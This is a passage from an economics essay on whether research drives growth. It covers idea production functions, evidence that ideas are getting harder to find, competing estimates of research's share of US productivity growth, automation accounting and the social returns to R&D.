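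Jones's model assumes exponential population growth, just as Romer's assumes that each researcher adds a constant percentage to knowledge. Critics could call both assumptions convenient, but Jones replies that populations do grow in proportion to their size, because people reproduce, while nothing comparable makes ideas grow this way. This is a reasonable defence, but fertility in rich countries is already too low to keep their populations growing without immigration, so Jones's assumption may describe the past better than the future.

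### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for direct evidence on β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of productivity by the effective number of researchers and called the result research productivity, which would stay constant if β were zero. They found that it has fallen sharply across many industries, products and firms.

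For the United States as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the output of research by TFP growth. It measures research effort by national investment in intellectual property, which includes software as well as R&D, divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Dividing by wages turns spending into an approximate number of people. Since the 1930s, effort has risen many times over while TFP growth has stayed flat or declined. If λ is 1, this implies a β of about 3.

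The estimate doesn't depend much on the choice of wages. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, so graduate wages may understate how fast the price of a good researcher has risen. To allow for this, the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom and colleagues, 2019) adds a percentage point a year to wage growth, and β falls to 2.5. With GDP per person in place of wages, β is 2.6. In both versions, research productivity falls by a little over 4 percent a year, halving about every 16 or 17 years.

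Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. Over about four decades, the number of researchers needed for each doubling rose more than 18-fold, so research effort grew by just under 7 percent a year. With λ = 1 and steady progress, β is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of the technology, which is 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2.

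For computer chips, β is far below the national figure because chip density grew much more than research effort. At 35 percent a year, density rises about a millionfold in forty years, while research effort increased 18-fold. For corn and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7, because research effort rose substantially while yields only about doubled between 1960 and 2015.

Research productivity also fell in most of the other cases. From 1970 to 2014, effort in American drug research rose by a factor of nine, and the number of new drugs approved per effective researcher fell by a factor of five. Cotton is a partial exception, because research productivity rose by about 2 percent a year under one of two definitions of cotton research.

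These results make β = 0 hard to defend, even for individual products. The value of 3 is less certain, because TFP can change for reasons unrelated to ideas. Even if TFP measured only the effect of ideas, it would grow at the same rate as ideas only if σ is 1, as Jones (2022) adds in the published version of his article.

### Missing laboratories and rising patents

Researchers also need laboratories, instruments and computers. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) argues that leaving these out of the analysis can make ideas look harder to find when researchers merely lack equipment. The paper estimates an idea production function for the United States from 1968 to 2019, with new patent applications as the output and researchers and research capital as the inputs.

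Growiec and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between research capital and researchers is 0.7 to 0.8, which makes them complements. Research capital grew by 3.4 percent a year, close to the 3.2 percent growth in patent applications, while the number of researchers grew by 2.1 percent. Once they allow for both inputs, the remaining productivity of research fluctuates around a constant level. They conclude that finding ideas now requires better equipment, and that more investment in equipment could prevent the slowdown that β implies.

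As a rough calculation, suppose researchers and equipment each account for half of research costs and the elasticity is 0.75. Suddenly doubling the number of researchers in the same laboratories would raise the flow of ideas by 39 percent, almost the same as with λ = 0.5. No number of additional researchers could raise it more than eightfold. This limit would ease as firms built more laboratories, so the objection applies more to the first years of a research boom than to its eventual size.

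The result itself warrants caution for two reasons. First, Growiec and colleagues construct research capital by adding up past R&D investment and writing off 15 percent a year. In the national accounts, R&D investment includes researchers' pay, so the series may track past research effort as much as laboratories. Second, the result depends on how they measure output. Patent applications per researcher rose by 1.1 percent a year, but new applications as a share of patents already in force, again per researcher, fell by 1.3 percent a year. The second measure is closer to the one Bloom and his co-authors use, since it compares new ideas with the existing stock. With λ = 1, the second measure implies a β of about 0.5, well above zero but far below 3.

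Fort and colleagues object on different grounds. They matched patents to confidential census data on all American firms with employees and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. The ratio fell among firms listed on the stock market, which many earlier studies relied on. Firms' patenting also responded more strongly to their own R&D spending over time. In the late 1970s, firms that spent 1 percent more obtained 0.26 percent more patents, and by the 2010s they obtained 0.48 percent more.

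Firms with more new patents also continued to increase their sales per worker faster. The decline was in the growth that patents don't explain, so Fort and colleagues conclude that growth has become harder to find but ideas have not. They acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. If unpatented ideas matter more for growth and have become scarcer, the finding is weak evidence about ideas in general.

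For predicting the effect of research on output, it matters less than one might expect whether ideas have become harder to find or now do less for output. In the semi-endogenous model, the effect depends only on the ratio σ ÷ β, which can be calculated from a given history of steady growth once λ is known. A small σ (ideas do little for output) can produce the same path as a large β (ideas are hard to find).

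The cause of the unexplained slowdown matters more. If regulation or weak competition held output back while ideas continued to raise it, TFP growth understates what research contributed. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may instead be gaining less from one another's ideas than they used to. In that case, research would be worth less to society than before, however many patents it produced.

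### Doubling research effort

To apply the model to the problem from the last section, let λ = 1, σ = 1 and β = 3, and suppose research effort grows by 3 percent a year. Ideas and output per person then grow by 1 percent a year. Three percent is close to the growth of research employment in the OECD, China and Russia combined, which Jones puts at 3.2 percent a year from 1991 to 2003 and 3.0 percent from 2003 to 2018. Research effort can't grow this fast forever if the population grows more slowly, but it could do so for decades.

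Now multiply research effort by k overnight, and let it go on growing by 3 percent a year from the new level. Jones's appendix gives the stock of ideas at every later date. Dividing the path with extra research by the path without it gives the factor by which output is higher after t years:

[k − (k − 1) × e^(−0.03t)]^(1/3)

At the start, t is zero and the factor is 1, since nobody has discovered anything new yet. As t grows, the exponential term shrinks toward zero and the factor approaches the cube root of k.

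Output rises slowly at first because, in the model, the stock of ideas depends on all the research ever done. When effort grows by 3 percent a year, past research adds up to about 33 years of work at today's rate. Doubling effort adds roughly one extra year's worth in the first year, or 3 percent of the total. Because β is 3, total research has to rise by 3 percent to raise the stock of ideas by 1 percent, so output is about 1 percent higher after a year.

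Other values of λ and β fit the same history equally well. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, research effort that grows by 3 percent a year still produces 1 percent growth, because only the ratio of λ to β matters on a steady path. But with these values, more of any sudden increase in research effort goes into duplicated work, so the gains arrive more slowly.

| Change in research effort | After 10 years | After 30 years | In the end |
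|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled, λ = 1 and β = 3 | +8% | +17% | +26% |
| Doubled, λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5 | +4% | +10% | +26% |
| Tenfold, λ = 1 and β = 3 | +49% | +85% | +115% |
| Tenfold, λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5 | +19% | +47% | +115% |

Each figure compares output with what it would have been at the same date without the extra research. Even a permanent tenfold increase in research has only a level effect, eventually leaving people a little more than twice as rich as they would otherwise have been. The effect on growth is large but temporary. In the third row, growth immediately jumps from 1 to 10 percent a year, falls to 3 percent after ten years and then returns towards 1 percent. With λ = 0.5, it never gets above 3.2 percent.

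How fast growth returns to its long-run rate depends heavily on β. Suppose the long-run rate is 1 percent and extra research has raised growth to 2 percent. Jones calculates that half of the increase is gone after 14 years if β is 3, but that this would take 203 years if the whole economy had the chip industry's β of 0.2. A research boom in a low-β part of the economy could therefore look like a permanent change in growth to anyone alive at the time.

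The calculation also assumes that ideas raise output as soon as someone has them. But firms first have to develop products, win approval for them and persuade customers to buy them. For the semiconductor industry, Bloom and colleagues allow five years between R&D spending and its effect on productivity. A five-year delay would cut the ten-year gain from doubling research from 8 percent to about 4 percent.

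### The comparison with wages

Hulten's theorem, applied to research's 3 percent share of wages, implies that doubling every researcher's productivity would produce a one-time increase in output of 1.3 percent. If doubling researchers' productivity has the same effect as doubling their number, the semi-endogenous model predicts that output would be 4 to 8 percent higher after ten years and 26 percent higher in the long run. Allowing for the extra capital that higher productivity attracts, as the OECD economists did, would raise the 1.3 percent estimate only to about 1.9 percent.

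Elasticities show the same gap. In the long run, output rises in the model by a third of a percent for every 1 percent of extra research effort. That is about 18 times the 0.018 percent implied by research's share of output, which is 1.8 percent when measured by pay. Wage shares are still fairly accurate for estimating the effect on next year's GDP, because extra research raises output slowly. With λ = 1 and no delays, doubling research effort takes more than a year to raise output by 1.3 percent, the gain its wage share implies, and with λ = 0.5 it takes more than three years.

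The model's figures all refer to the world's research effort, because ideas cross borders. As Jones points out, nobody thinks that Luxembourg or Singapore grows only through the discoveries of its own researchers. The gains are much smaller when only one country increases its effort. If a country with a fifth of the world's researchers, roughly the American share, doubles its effort, world effort rises by 20 percent. With λ = 1, output is then 1.7 percent higher after ten years, 3.8 percent higher after thirty and 6.3 percent higher in the long run. With λ = 0.5, the ten-year gain is 0.9 percent, which is less than the wage share implies.

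Those gains would go to every country that could use the ideas, while the 1.3 percent applies to one country's output. If doubling American research raised output by 1.7 percent everywhere, the world would gain several times as much as the United States. It is uncertain how quickly ideas spread and how much of the research in countries such as China advances the world's knowledge rather than adapting existing technology. Counting every researcher equally, as in the 3 percent growth figure, ignores both uncertainties.

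### How secure is the value of one third?

Doubling research eventually multiplies output by 2^γ. Some studies of migration suggest that γ is larger than a third. Jones cites Arkolakis, Lee and Peters, who used European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 and found values from 0.7 to 1.3. Michael Peters found 0.89 from the settlement of East Germans in West Germany after the Second World War. At 0.89, doubling research would eventually raise output by 85 percent. But these studies compare regions, and a region can grow by attracting activity from its neighbours, which adds nothing to the national total. Also, if γ were 0.89, research effort growing by 3 percent a year would have raised productivity by 2.7 percent a year, far more than the 1 percent in the example.

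The historical estimate of γ has weaknesses too. It divides the productivity growth that research caused by the growth of research effort, and economists can't measure either accurately. If true research effort, including the work that R&D surveys miss, grew by only 1.5 percent a year and produced the same 1 percent growth in ideas, γ would be two thirds and doubling effort would eventually raise output by 59 percent. If effort did grow by 3 percent a year but research caused only half of the 1 percent growth, γ would be one sixth and the gain would be 12 percent.

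## How much past growth research accounts for

The gain from doubling research depends on how much past growth research caused. Estimates for the United States since about 1950 range from a tenth to four fifths of growth. They use similar data and mostly similar figures for output growth, but differ in whether they credit research with the investment that follows a discovery and in how they treat unexplained growth.

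### Jones's accounts since 1950

US GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950. Jones divides this growth among six sources, using his semi-endogenous model for the part that comes from ideas.

| Source of growth | Points a year | Works through research? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | 0 | No |
| Education | 0.5 | Not in these accounts |
| Share of people with jobs | 0.2 | No |
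| Better use of talent | 0.3 | Perhaps a little |
| Rising share of people in research | 0.7 | Yes |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Yes |

Average schooling rose by slightly less than a year per decade in the twentieth century. A year of schooling typically raises pay by 5 to 7 percent, so education added about half a percentage point a year to growth. The share of Americans with jobs rose from around 55 percent to 62 percent as more women took paid work, which added another 0.2 points.

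That leaves 1.3 points for TFP. Jones assigns 0.3 of them to better use of talent, though he admits the number is uncertain. He and three co-authors had found that falling discrimination against women and Black Americans raised growth in output per worker by that much between 1960 and 2010. Other economists have found that American manufacturing got worse at allocating its resources, although at least two thirds of the apparent decline may be measurement error.

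The remaining 1.0 point comes from ideas, though Jones doesn't measure their contribution by counting discoveries or tracing their effects. He assumes that γ is 1/3 and that the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, so population growth contributes 0.33 points. The other 0.67 points must then come from a rising share of people in research. That share would have had to grow by 2 percent a year.

Population growth counts as research here because a larger population contains more researchers, whose ideas everyone can use. Jones credits population growth with only about 20 percent of growth, but research as a whole accounts for half, or 1.0 of the 2.0 points. Education also makes researchers more able, but he holds their schooling constant. Some of the improvement in the use of talent probably occurred in research, since discrimination also kept women from becoming inventors.

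An earlier version of the same method attributes much more growth to research. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones 2014) attributes 58 percent of the growth in output per hour from 1950 to 2007 to rising research intensity, 21 percent to population and about 20 percent to human capital, which is mostly education. Research's share is the first two combined, which is 79 percent, or 1.6 percentage points a year. The later accounts subtract 0.3 points from this for better use of talent, 0.2 for the share of people with jobs and 0.1 for a higher estimate of education's contribution. Each explanation Jones adds reduces research's share, because that share is calculated as the growth left over after the other factors are counted.

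### The official accounts

Government statisticians start from research spending instead. The table below, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), covers private businesses outside farming from 1987 to 2024.

| Source of growth in output per hour | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Computers and other information equipment | 0.3 |
| R&D that firms own | 0.1 |
| Software and artistic works | 0.2 |
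| Other capital | 0.2 |
| A more educated and experienced workforce | 0.3 |
| TFP: spillovers from private R&D | 0.2 |
| TFP: everything else | 0.7 |
| Total | 2.0 |

R&D has two rows because a discovery can benefit both its owner and other firms. For the owner, a patented process is an asset like a machine, and statisticians weight growth in each asset by the share of income it earns. R&D assets grew by 4.7 percent a year and hours worked by 0.9 percent, so R&D per hour grew by 3.8 percent. A contribution of 0.1 points implies that these assets earned roughly 3 percent of income. This weighting follows the logic of Hulten's theorem, and it again gives research a small role because it includes only the income the owner can keep.

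To estimate spillovers, the Bureau builds a separate stock of past R&D. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* explains that this stock loses value more slowly than the owner's asset, because knowledge takes time to spread and stays useful to other firms for longer. In simplified form, the contribution is

rate of return × (yearly net addition to the stock ÷ output).

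The Bureau has assumed a 30 percent return on private R&D. At that rate, a contribution of 0.2 percentage points to growth requires net additions to the R&D stock equal to about 0.67 percent of output. If the true return were 60 percent, the same research would have contributed 0.4 points. The official figure therefore depends on the assumed return, much as Jones's figure depends on an assumption about the residual.

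The Bureau of Labor Statistics advises adding both rows to get the total effect of private R&D, which comes to 0.3 points a year, or 15 percent of growth in output per hour. Older work by the same agency points to an effect of similar size. *The contribution of R&D to productivity growth* (Sveikauskas, 1986) put the direct contribution to postwar growth at 0.1 to 0.2 points and found that R&D had no substantial part in the slowdown after 1973.

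The more recent slowdown looks much the same. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, TFP growth fell from 1.3 percent a year in 2000–2007 to 0.6 percent in 2007–2019, while the contribution of R&D spillovers fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 points. Something other than the amount of private research must explain most of the slowdown. Research could still have contributed if each dollar of R&D began to produce less, because a statistician who assumes a constant return would attribute that loss to other factors.

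Diego Comin reached a similarly small estimate in a 2004 article, *R&D: A Small Contribution to Productivity Growth*, based on how much firms spend on research. If innovations earned their owners far more than they cost, more firms would take up research until the extra profit disappeared. Modest spending on R&D therefore suggests that research adds modestly to growth, and Comin put the upper limit at 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year. His reasoning works best for technology built into products that users have to buy, which he thinks is most technology. A better way of proving dough, which any baker can copy for free, could add to growth without adding to anyone's profits.

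### How Erdil and Barnett reach 20 percent

Erdil and Barnett start from the official estimate that private R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) between 1988 and 2022. Over that period, TFP grew by 0.8 percent a year and output per hour by 1.9 percent.

They then add government-funded research, which makes up only about a quarter of R&D spending but may have larger spillovers. They cite an estimate by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens that public research accounts for about a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points. Together, private and public research add 0.4 points. That is half of TFP growth but only 21 percent of growth in output per hour, which Erdil and Barnett round to 20 percent.

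Erdil and Barnett's figure leaves out the R&D that firms own. The 0.2 points match only the spillover row, both in the 2026 table and in the earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 1987 to 2022. The 0.1 points from R&D that firms own are part of capital deepening, which Erdil and Barnett treat as separate from research. Adding them gives 0.5 points, or 26 percent.

Estimates may also overstate research's contribution. In *R&D and Productivity Growth*, a literature review, Sveikauskas warns that counting government and business research as separate investments leads to some double counting. For example, a university might discover how a protein works, and a drug company might use the discovery to develop a medicine. Estimates of the return on public research and of the return on the company's R&D may both include the medicine's benefits.

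The match that Erdil and Barnett find between their growth estimates and spending is probably a coincidence. They attribute 50 percent of productivity growth to capital deepening and 10 percent to private R&D, a ratio of five to one. The United States spends about 5 trillion dollars a year on capital and, they say, 1 trillion on private R&D, which is the same ratio. But the 10 percent consists of spillovers, and firms have no reason to invest for benefits that go to others. Spending should instead be compared with the 0.1 points that owners keep, and capital other than R&D contributes about eight times as much as that. One trillion dollars is also closer to all American R&D than to the part that business pays for.

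### Investment that follows from better ideas

A larger problem with the 20 percent figure is that it treats capital deepening as a separate cause of growth. Better technology leads firms to buy more equipment, as the OECD economists assumed when they multiplied TFP gains by 1.5. If a bakery buys another oven because a new method has made ovens more productive, standard growth accounting attributes the extra output to the oven, even though the owner would not have bought it without the method.

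The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Let α be capital's share of income. Growth in output per hour is then

g = TFP growth + α × growth of capital per hour.

(This leaves out changes in the workforce.) Over long periods, American capital has grown about as fast as output, so capital per hour grows at the rate g as well. Substituting and solving gives

g = TFP growth ÷ (1 − α).

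With α = 0.4, every 0.1 points of TFP growth lead to 0.17 points of growth in output per hour. Research's 0.4 points therefore lead to 0.67 points, or 35 percent of the 1.9 percent growth that Erdil and Barnett set out to explain. Including the R&D that firms own raises the 0.4 points to 0.5, which lead to 0.83 points, or 44 percent. The 44 percent is slightly too high, because some of the growth in R&D assets is a response to better technology and is already counted in the 0.67.

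The official figures fit this calculation well. TFP added 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, and workers' education and experience added 0.3. Dividing the sum by 0.6 gives 2.0, the growth rate of output per hour. Almost all the capital deepening since 1987 could therefore be a response to better technology and better-trained workers. Jones gives capital no credit, while Erdil and Barnett give it about half, because he compares capital growth with output growth and they compare it with growth in hours worked.

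The same multiplier applies to every source of TFP growth, not just research, and to cheaper labour from automation. A better manager, for example, would make new ovens worth buying just as a better recipe does. Someone also has to save to pay for the additional capital. The right figure for forecasting how much richer research will make people, after allowing for those savings, is between 0.4 and 0.67 points. But 0.67 points is the better estimate of how much slower past growth would have been without research.

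### Comparing the estimates

Jones's measure of TFP includes the induced investment, which makes his accounts look further from the official ones than they are. Multiplying his 1.0 point for ideas by 0.6 gives 0.6 points of ordinary TFP growth, compared with Erdil and Barnett's 0.4. The estimates of 50 and 20 percent therefore differ by 0.2 points a year when both are expressed as ordinary TFP growth.

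| Estimate | Points a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Official figures, spillovers from private R&D | 0.2 | 10% |
| Official figures, all private R&D | 0.3 | 15% |
| Erdil and Barnett, private and public spillovers | 0.4 | 21% |
| The same with induced investment | 0.67 | 35% |
| The same with R&D that firms own | 0.83 | 44% |
| Jones, since 1950 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Fernald and Jones, 1950–2007 | 1.6 | 79% |

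Jones's row refers to output per person and the others to output per hour, and the periods differ.

The expected benefit of more research depends on which of these rows is used. If ideas added 0.67 points a year instead of 1.0, while research effort grew by 3 percent a year, γ would be 0.22 instead of a third. Doubling research would then eventually raise output by 17 percent instead of 26 percent. Both figures are many times the 1.3 percent that research's share of wages implies. The calculation is rough because the 3 percent refers to researchers in many countries, while Erdil and Barnett counted only American research.

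### Productivity growth without R&D

Subtracting Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 points from TFP growth of 0.9 leaves 0.5 points. Better use of talent might account for about 0.2 points of that, if Jones's estimate also holds for recent decades. The other 0.3 points could come from many sources, including returns to scale and movement of resources between uses, both of which the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists among the influences on TFP.

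A manager who reorganises a warehouse can raise output per hour without any R&D. Workers at an aircraft factory assemble the hundredth plane faster than the tenth because they have had practice, which economists call learning by doing. Productivity also rises through diffusion, as when a farmer adopts a seed that the neighbours have planted for years, although the research behind it happened long ago.

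Erdil and Barnett think research doesn't explain most growth in total factor productivity (TFP), because TFP differs so much between places and periods for reasons other than research. Jones himself gives the example of Italy and Spain, where TFP fell for two decades. He concludes that these countries were using their resources less well, since they can't have lost ideas.

But a source that explains differences between countries doesn't necessarily explain growth over a lifetime. A country that eliminates all its misallocation can gain nothing more that way, and a farmer who already plants the best seed has to wait for a better one. Learning by doing may also run out unless new products give workers something new to learn. The other sources therefore depend partly on research. They can still contribute to growth over seventy years, because catching up can take that long. Better use of talent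 alone may have added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth for half a century.

Research and learning by doing are hard to tell apart in aggregate historical data. Part of Jones's evidence for research is that his model explains how growth continues as the population grows. But he points out that the classic learning-by-doing models Kenneth Arrow and Marvin Frankel published in 1962 also predict faster growth when the population grows faster. In those models, people discover better methods as a by-product of ordinary work, and more people doing more work discover more of them. If that were the main source of ideas, Jones's figure of 1.0 point would be about right for the contribution of ideas but far too high for that of R&D.

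If management, learning by doing and diffusion produced half of the 1.0 point, research's share of growth in Jones's accounts would fall from 50 to 25 percent, below Erdil and Barnett's figure after the correction for investment. Nobody can currently rule this out, because management and practice are hard to measure across a whole economy, and economists have no estimate of the stock of past management improvements to compare with the stock of past R&D.

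Jones also suspects that official statistics understate research effort, partly because they leave out most of the work of starting new firms. If that work counted as research, research could account for most of the unexplained growth, but it would also make up much more than 3 or 4 percent of pay. A fair comparison has to use the same definition of research when measuring its share of pay and its contribution to growth.

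### Ideas from abroad

The official spillover estimate counts only R&D that American firms pay for. If a Japanese company invents a better machine tool and an American factory buys or imitates it, the factory's productivity rises, and some of the gain appears in unexplained American TFP. Fernald and Jones instead count researchers in all the advanced economies, and the number of these researchers grew by 4.2 percent a year. They leave out China and India because they think the two countries' past contribution to the technological frontier was probably negligible.

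The share of American growth that research explains depends partly on how useful foreign research is in the United States. About four fifths of the world's researchers work in other countries. If American research adds 0.4 points to TFP growth, and each foreign researcher adds a tenth as much to American productivity as an American researcher does, foreign research would add another 0.16 points. If each adds a quarter as much, foreign research would add another 0.4 points, and research would explain nearly all of the 0.9 points of TFP growth. Both fractions are hypothetical, but they show that foreign ideas alone could close the gap between Jones's figure and Erdil and Barnett's.

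The 3 to 4 percent of American wages that goes to research pays for only part of the growth that research brings to the country, because some of that growth comes from ideas developed abroad. Comparing research's cost with its contribution is simpler for the world as a whole, since no ideas arrive from outside.

### How much came from automation

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti analyze past growth by looking at tasks instead of research spending. In their latest draft, from March 2026, they estimate that at least 87 percent of TFP growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 depended on machines taking over work that people used to do.

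In their model, output requires many tasks, and either machines or people can do each one. Firms switch a task to machines once that becomes cheaper. At the moment of the switch, the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep improving much faster than people do. A typist in 2020 would type a letter on a manual typewriter about as fast as one in 1950, but office equipment improved enormously over that period.

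The calculation depends on how many tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each sector and estimate which ones machines did in each decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and then took over roughly 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the ones that are left and get more done in each. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, this adds 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points a year, to a measure of productivity per worker that in fact grew by 2.3 points. Improvements in people's own performance, plus every improvement that affects all tasks equally, therefore come to about −0.1 points. To produce the observed TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year, machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people:

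−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2,

where 0.35 is capital's average share of income. These figures are bounds, because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms on average automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the typical task still done by people.

They then suppose that machines kept improving at the same rate after 1950 but took over no more tasks. Because tasks are complements, the machines' tasks would have made up a shrinking share of total costs. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023; it was actually 42 percent. TFP would have grown by about 0.2 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent.

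The loss is smaller in the individual industries studied, partly because most of those calculations start later and leave less time for losses to build up. Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated about half of TFP growth in retail and software, 57 percent in motor vehicles and 20 percent in computers. In farming, freezing it in 1950 would have eliminated 28 percent.

The 87 percent depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 57 percent if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, meaning that TFP would have fallen without further automation. Halving ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate has a much larger effect. Machines' lead over people drops from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, and improvements unrelated to automation could then explain nearly all TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti give no percentage for that case. A language model's reading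 of economic history is a weak basis for such an important number, and Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times.

Jones and Tonetti's results have also changed between drafts. In the January 2026 version, they found that freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth, and that machines improved at least 5 points a year faster than people. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), puts automation's share of past economic growth at "around half". That may be consistent with the March draft, since a loss of 1.0 point is most of TFP growth but only about half of growth in output per hour.

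Research's share of growth can be larger than the 13 percent left over from automation's 87 percent, because the same growth can depend on both. Suppose an engineer designs a machine that shapes loaves and a bakery installs it in place of hand work. The gain requires both the design and a bakery willing to change how it works, so each accounts for the whole gain and their shares add up to 200 percent. When Jones and Tonetti freeze automation, they assume that machines would have improved as they did, although they acknowledge that researchers would probably have worked on other things if firms could not automate new tasks. They do not run the opposite experiment, in which automation could continue but research stopped in 1950. In the part of their model that explains why machines improve, the improvements come from new ideas.

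The result partly supports both sides of the dispute. If it holds, most of the benefit of research reached the economy as machines spread through ordinary work, which fits Erdil and Barnett's emphasis on broad automation. But people could hand more and more tasks to machines only because the machines kept getting better, and much of that improvement came from the small group of workers whose job was to design them.

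## Measured returns to research for firms and for society

A researcher's pay leaves out the spillovers from her work because her employer can't collect them. Some go to rivals and later inventors, and others to customers. For example, if an engineer designs an oven that burns less gas, the bakeries that buy it save more on gas than they pay for the improvement.

Economists call the employer's gain from research the private return, and the gain to everyone, including the employer, the social return. The social return is usually larger, but it can be smaller if firms duplicate one another's research or profit mainly by taking rivals' sales ("business stealing").

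The gap between the returns to firms and to society can be very large in basic research. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, give the example of research on bacteria in Yellowstone National Park, which led to the gene-copying methods that the biotechnology industry depends on. No employer could have allowed for these later benefits when setting the biologists' pay.

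### The return to research as a whole

Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) and Lawrence Summers compare a country's total research spending, including failures, with the growth that results, instead of tracing such benefits one by one. Business stealing cancels out because one firm's gain is another's loss, and benefits to users, imitators and later inventors count if they raise output.

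If a country stopped all research for one year and then resumed the same projects, it would save a year's research spending but reach every later level of productivity a year late. If research would have raised output per person by 1.8 percent in that year, output would be about 1.8 percent lower in every later year than without the pause.

Let g be the growth that research causes in a year, r the discount rate, and x ÷ y research spending as a share of output. A gain of g in every future year is worth g ÷ r today, just as a deposit of 36 dollars at 5 percent interest pays 1.80 dollars a year forever. The ratio of benefits to costs is therefore

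(g ÷ r) ÷ (x ÷ y).

The United States has spent an average of 2.70 dollars on research for every 100 dollars of output. If that spending brings in 1.80 dollars a year, which is worth 36 dollars today, the ratio of benefits to spending is 36 ÷ 2.70, or 13.3. Jones and Summers report the same baseline. The calculation can ignore economic growth because growth increases the later gains and the postponed research budgets by the same factor.

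The ratio falls to 9.5 at a discount rate of 7 percent and to 6.7 at 10 percent. The internal rate of return, the discount rate at which costs and benefits are equal, is 67 percent.

Research's small share of the economy is not evidence that it matters little, because for a given amount of growth, a smaller research budget means a higher return. If research costing 1 percent of output had produced the same 1.8 percent growth, each dollar would have brought 36 dollars of benefits. At the current American share of 3.4 percent, each dollar would bring 10.60 dollars.

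However, the baseline assumes that research causes all growth in output per person, and the estimates in the last section disagree about that share. If research causes half of growth, the ratio of benefits to costs is 6.7. If it causes a fifth, roughly Erdil and Barnett's figure, the ratio is 2.7. With the baseline's other inputs unchanged, the costs of research would exceed its benefits only if it caused less than 7.5 percent of growth. Even the share attributed to private R&D in the official accounts, 15 percent, is above that.

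### Delay, investment and health

Jones and Summers adjust the baseline for several things it leaves out.

| Adjustment | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.3 |
| Benefits start after 6.5 years | $9.6 |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Gains from extra capital left out | $8.9 |
| Net private investment counted as a cost | $5.3 |
| All capital deepening counted as a cost | $4.0 |
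| Health research left out of the costs (20% of R&D) | $16.7 |
| Value of longer lives added to the benefits | $15.8 to $31.9 |
| Growth corrected for overstated inflation | $18.1 to $21.5 |

The 6.5-year delay is an average. Jones and Summers assume that development takes three years to pay off, applied research six and basic research twenty, and weight each by its share of spending. They use a higher discount rate for the delay than for the rest of the calculation. With the baseline's 5 percent rate throughout, the figure would be 10.8 dollars instead of 9.6. The delay has a much larger effect on the internal rate of return, which falls from 67 to 20 percent.

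Capital matters more, and its effect depends on how ideas enter production. A bakery may be able to use a better way of arranging its work with the ovens it already has. In that case, the gain attributable to research is the part that would occur without new equipment, about two thirds of the total. But a better microprocessor is worth nothing until a factory makes it, so that investment is part of the cost of using the idea. America's capital stock is about 3.5 times its yearly output, and keeping it in step with growth of 1.8 percent takes 6.3 percent of output a year. Adding the 2.7 percent spent on research brings the cost to 9.0 percent of output and the return to 4 dollars for each dollar spent. This is a joint return on research and equipment, so it is a poor guide to what research would earn if investment did not rise with it.

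Accounting for health can raise the estimated return to research in two ways. One is to leave out the cost of health research, since much of it aims to keep people alive longer, which GDP per person hardly records. The other is to count longer life as a kind of consumption. The return is then 15.8 dollars if health is worth a quarter of this wider consumption and grows by 1 percent a year, and 31.9 dollars if it is worth half and grows by 2.5 percent. Jones and Summers call these estimates especially speculative. They also credit research with the gains from clean water and campaigns against smoking, because both relied on discoveries about disease.

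They conclude that a return of 5 dollars per dollar spent is a conservative estimate and that it is difficult to get below 4. That is true of the adjustments in the table, but they also mention that half of productivity growth might need no research or investment. This would halve the lowest estimate to 2 dollars.

### One more dollar of research

The next dollar spent on research would return less than the average of 13 dollars if firms and governments choose the most promising projects first. Jones and Summers reply that the best projects are hard to recognise in advance. At one prominent venture capital firm, for example, the partners' initial scores for start-ups had almost no relation to how the companies later performed.

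Jones and Summers also calculate the return to extra research with an idea production function like Charles Jones's, in which λ measures duplication and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. An additional dollar spent on research returns between 3.7 and 11.4 dollars. The upper end is implausible, because every result above 9 requires a λ above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the flow of ideas. They also assume that research effort grows by only 2 percent a year. If research effort grew faster but produced the same growth, each extra researcher achieved less and the return is lower. Research looks worthwhile even at the bottom of the range, where doubling the number of researchers yields only 17 percent more ideas.

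These results depend on an assumed model. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy finds the economy-wide calculation compelling but says that it can't separate public from private research and that economists should at some point check it against data. Older checks used case studies. Zvi Griliches found in 1958 that research on hybrid corn had returned at least 7 dollars per dollar spent, and two later studies of 37 industrial innovations imply a median social return of 71 percent a year. These figures may overstate typical returns, because people rarely write case studies of inventions that failed.

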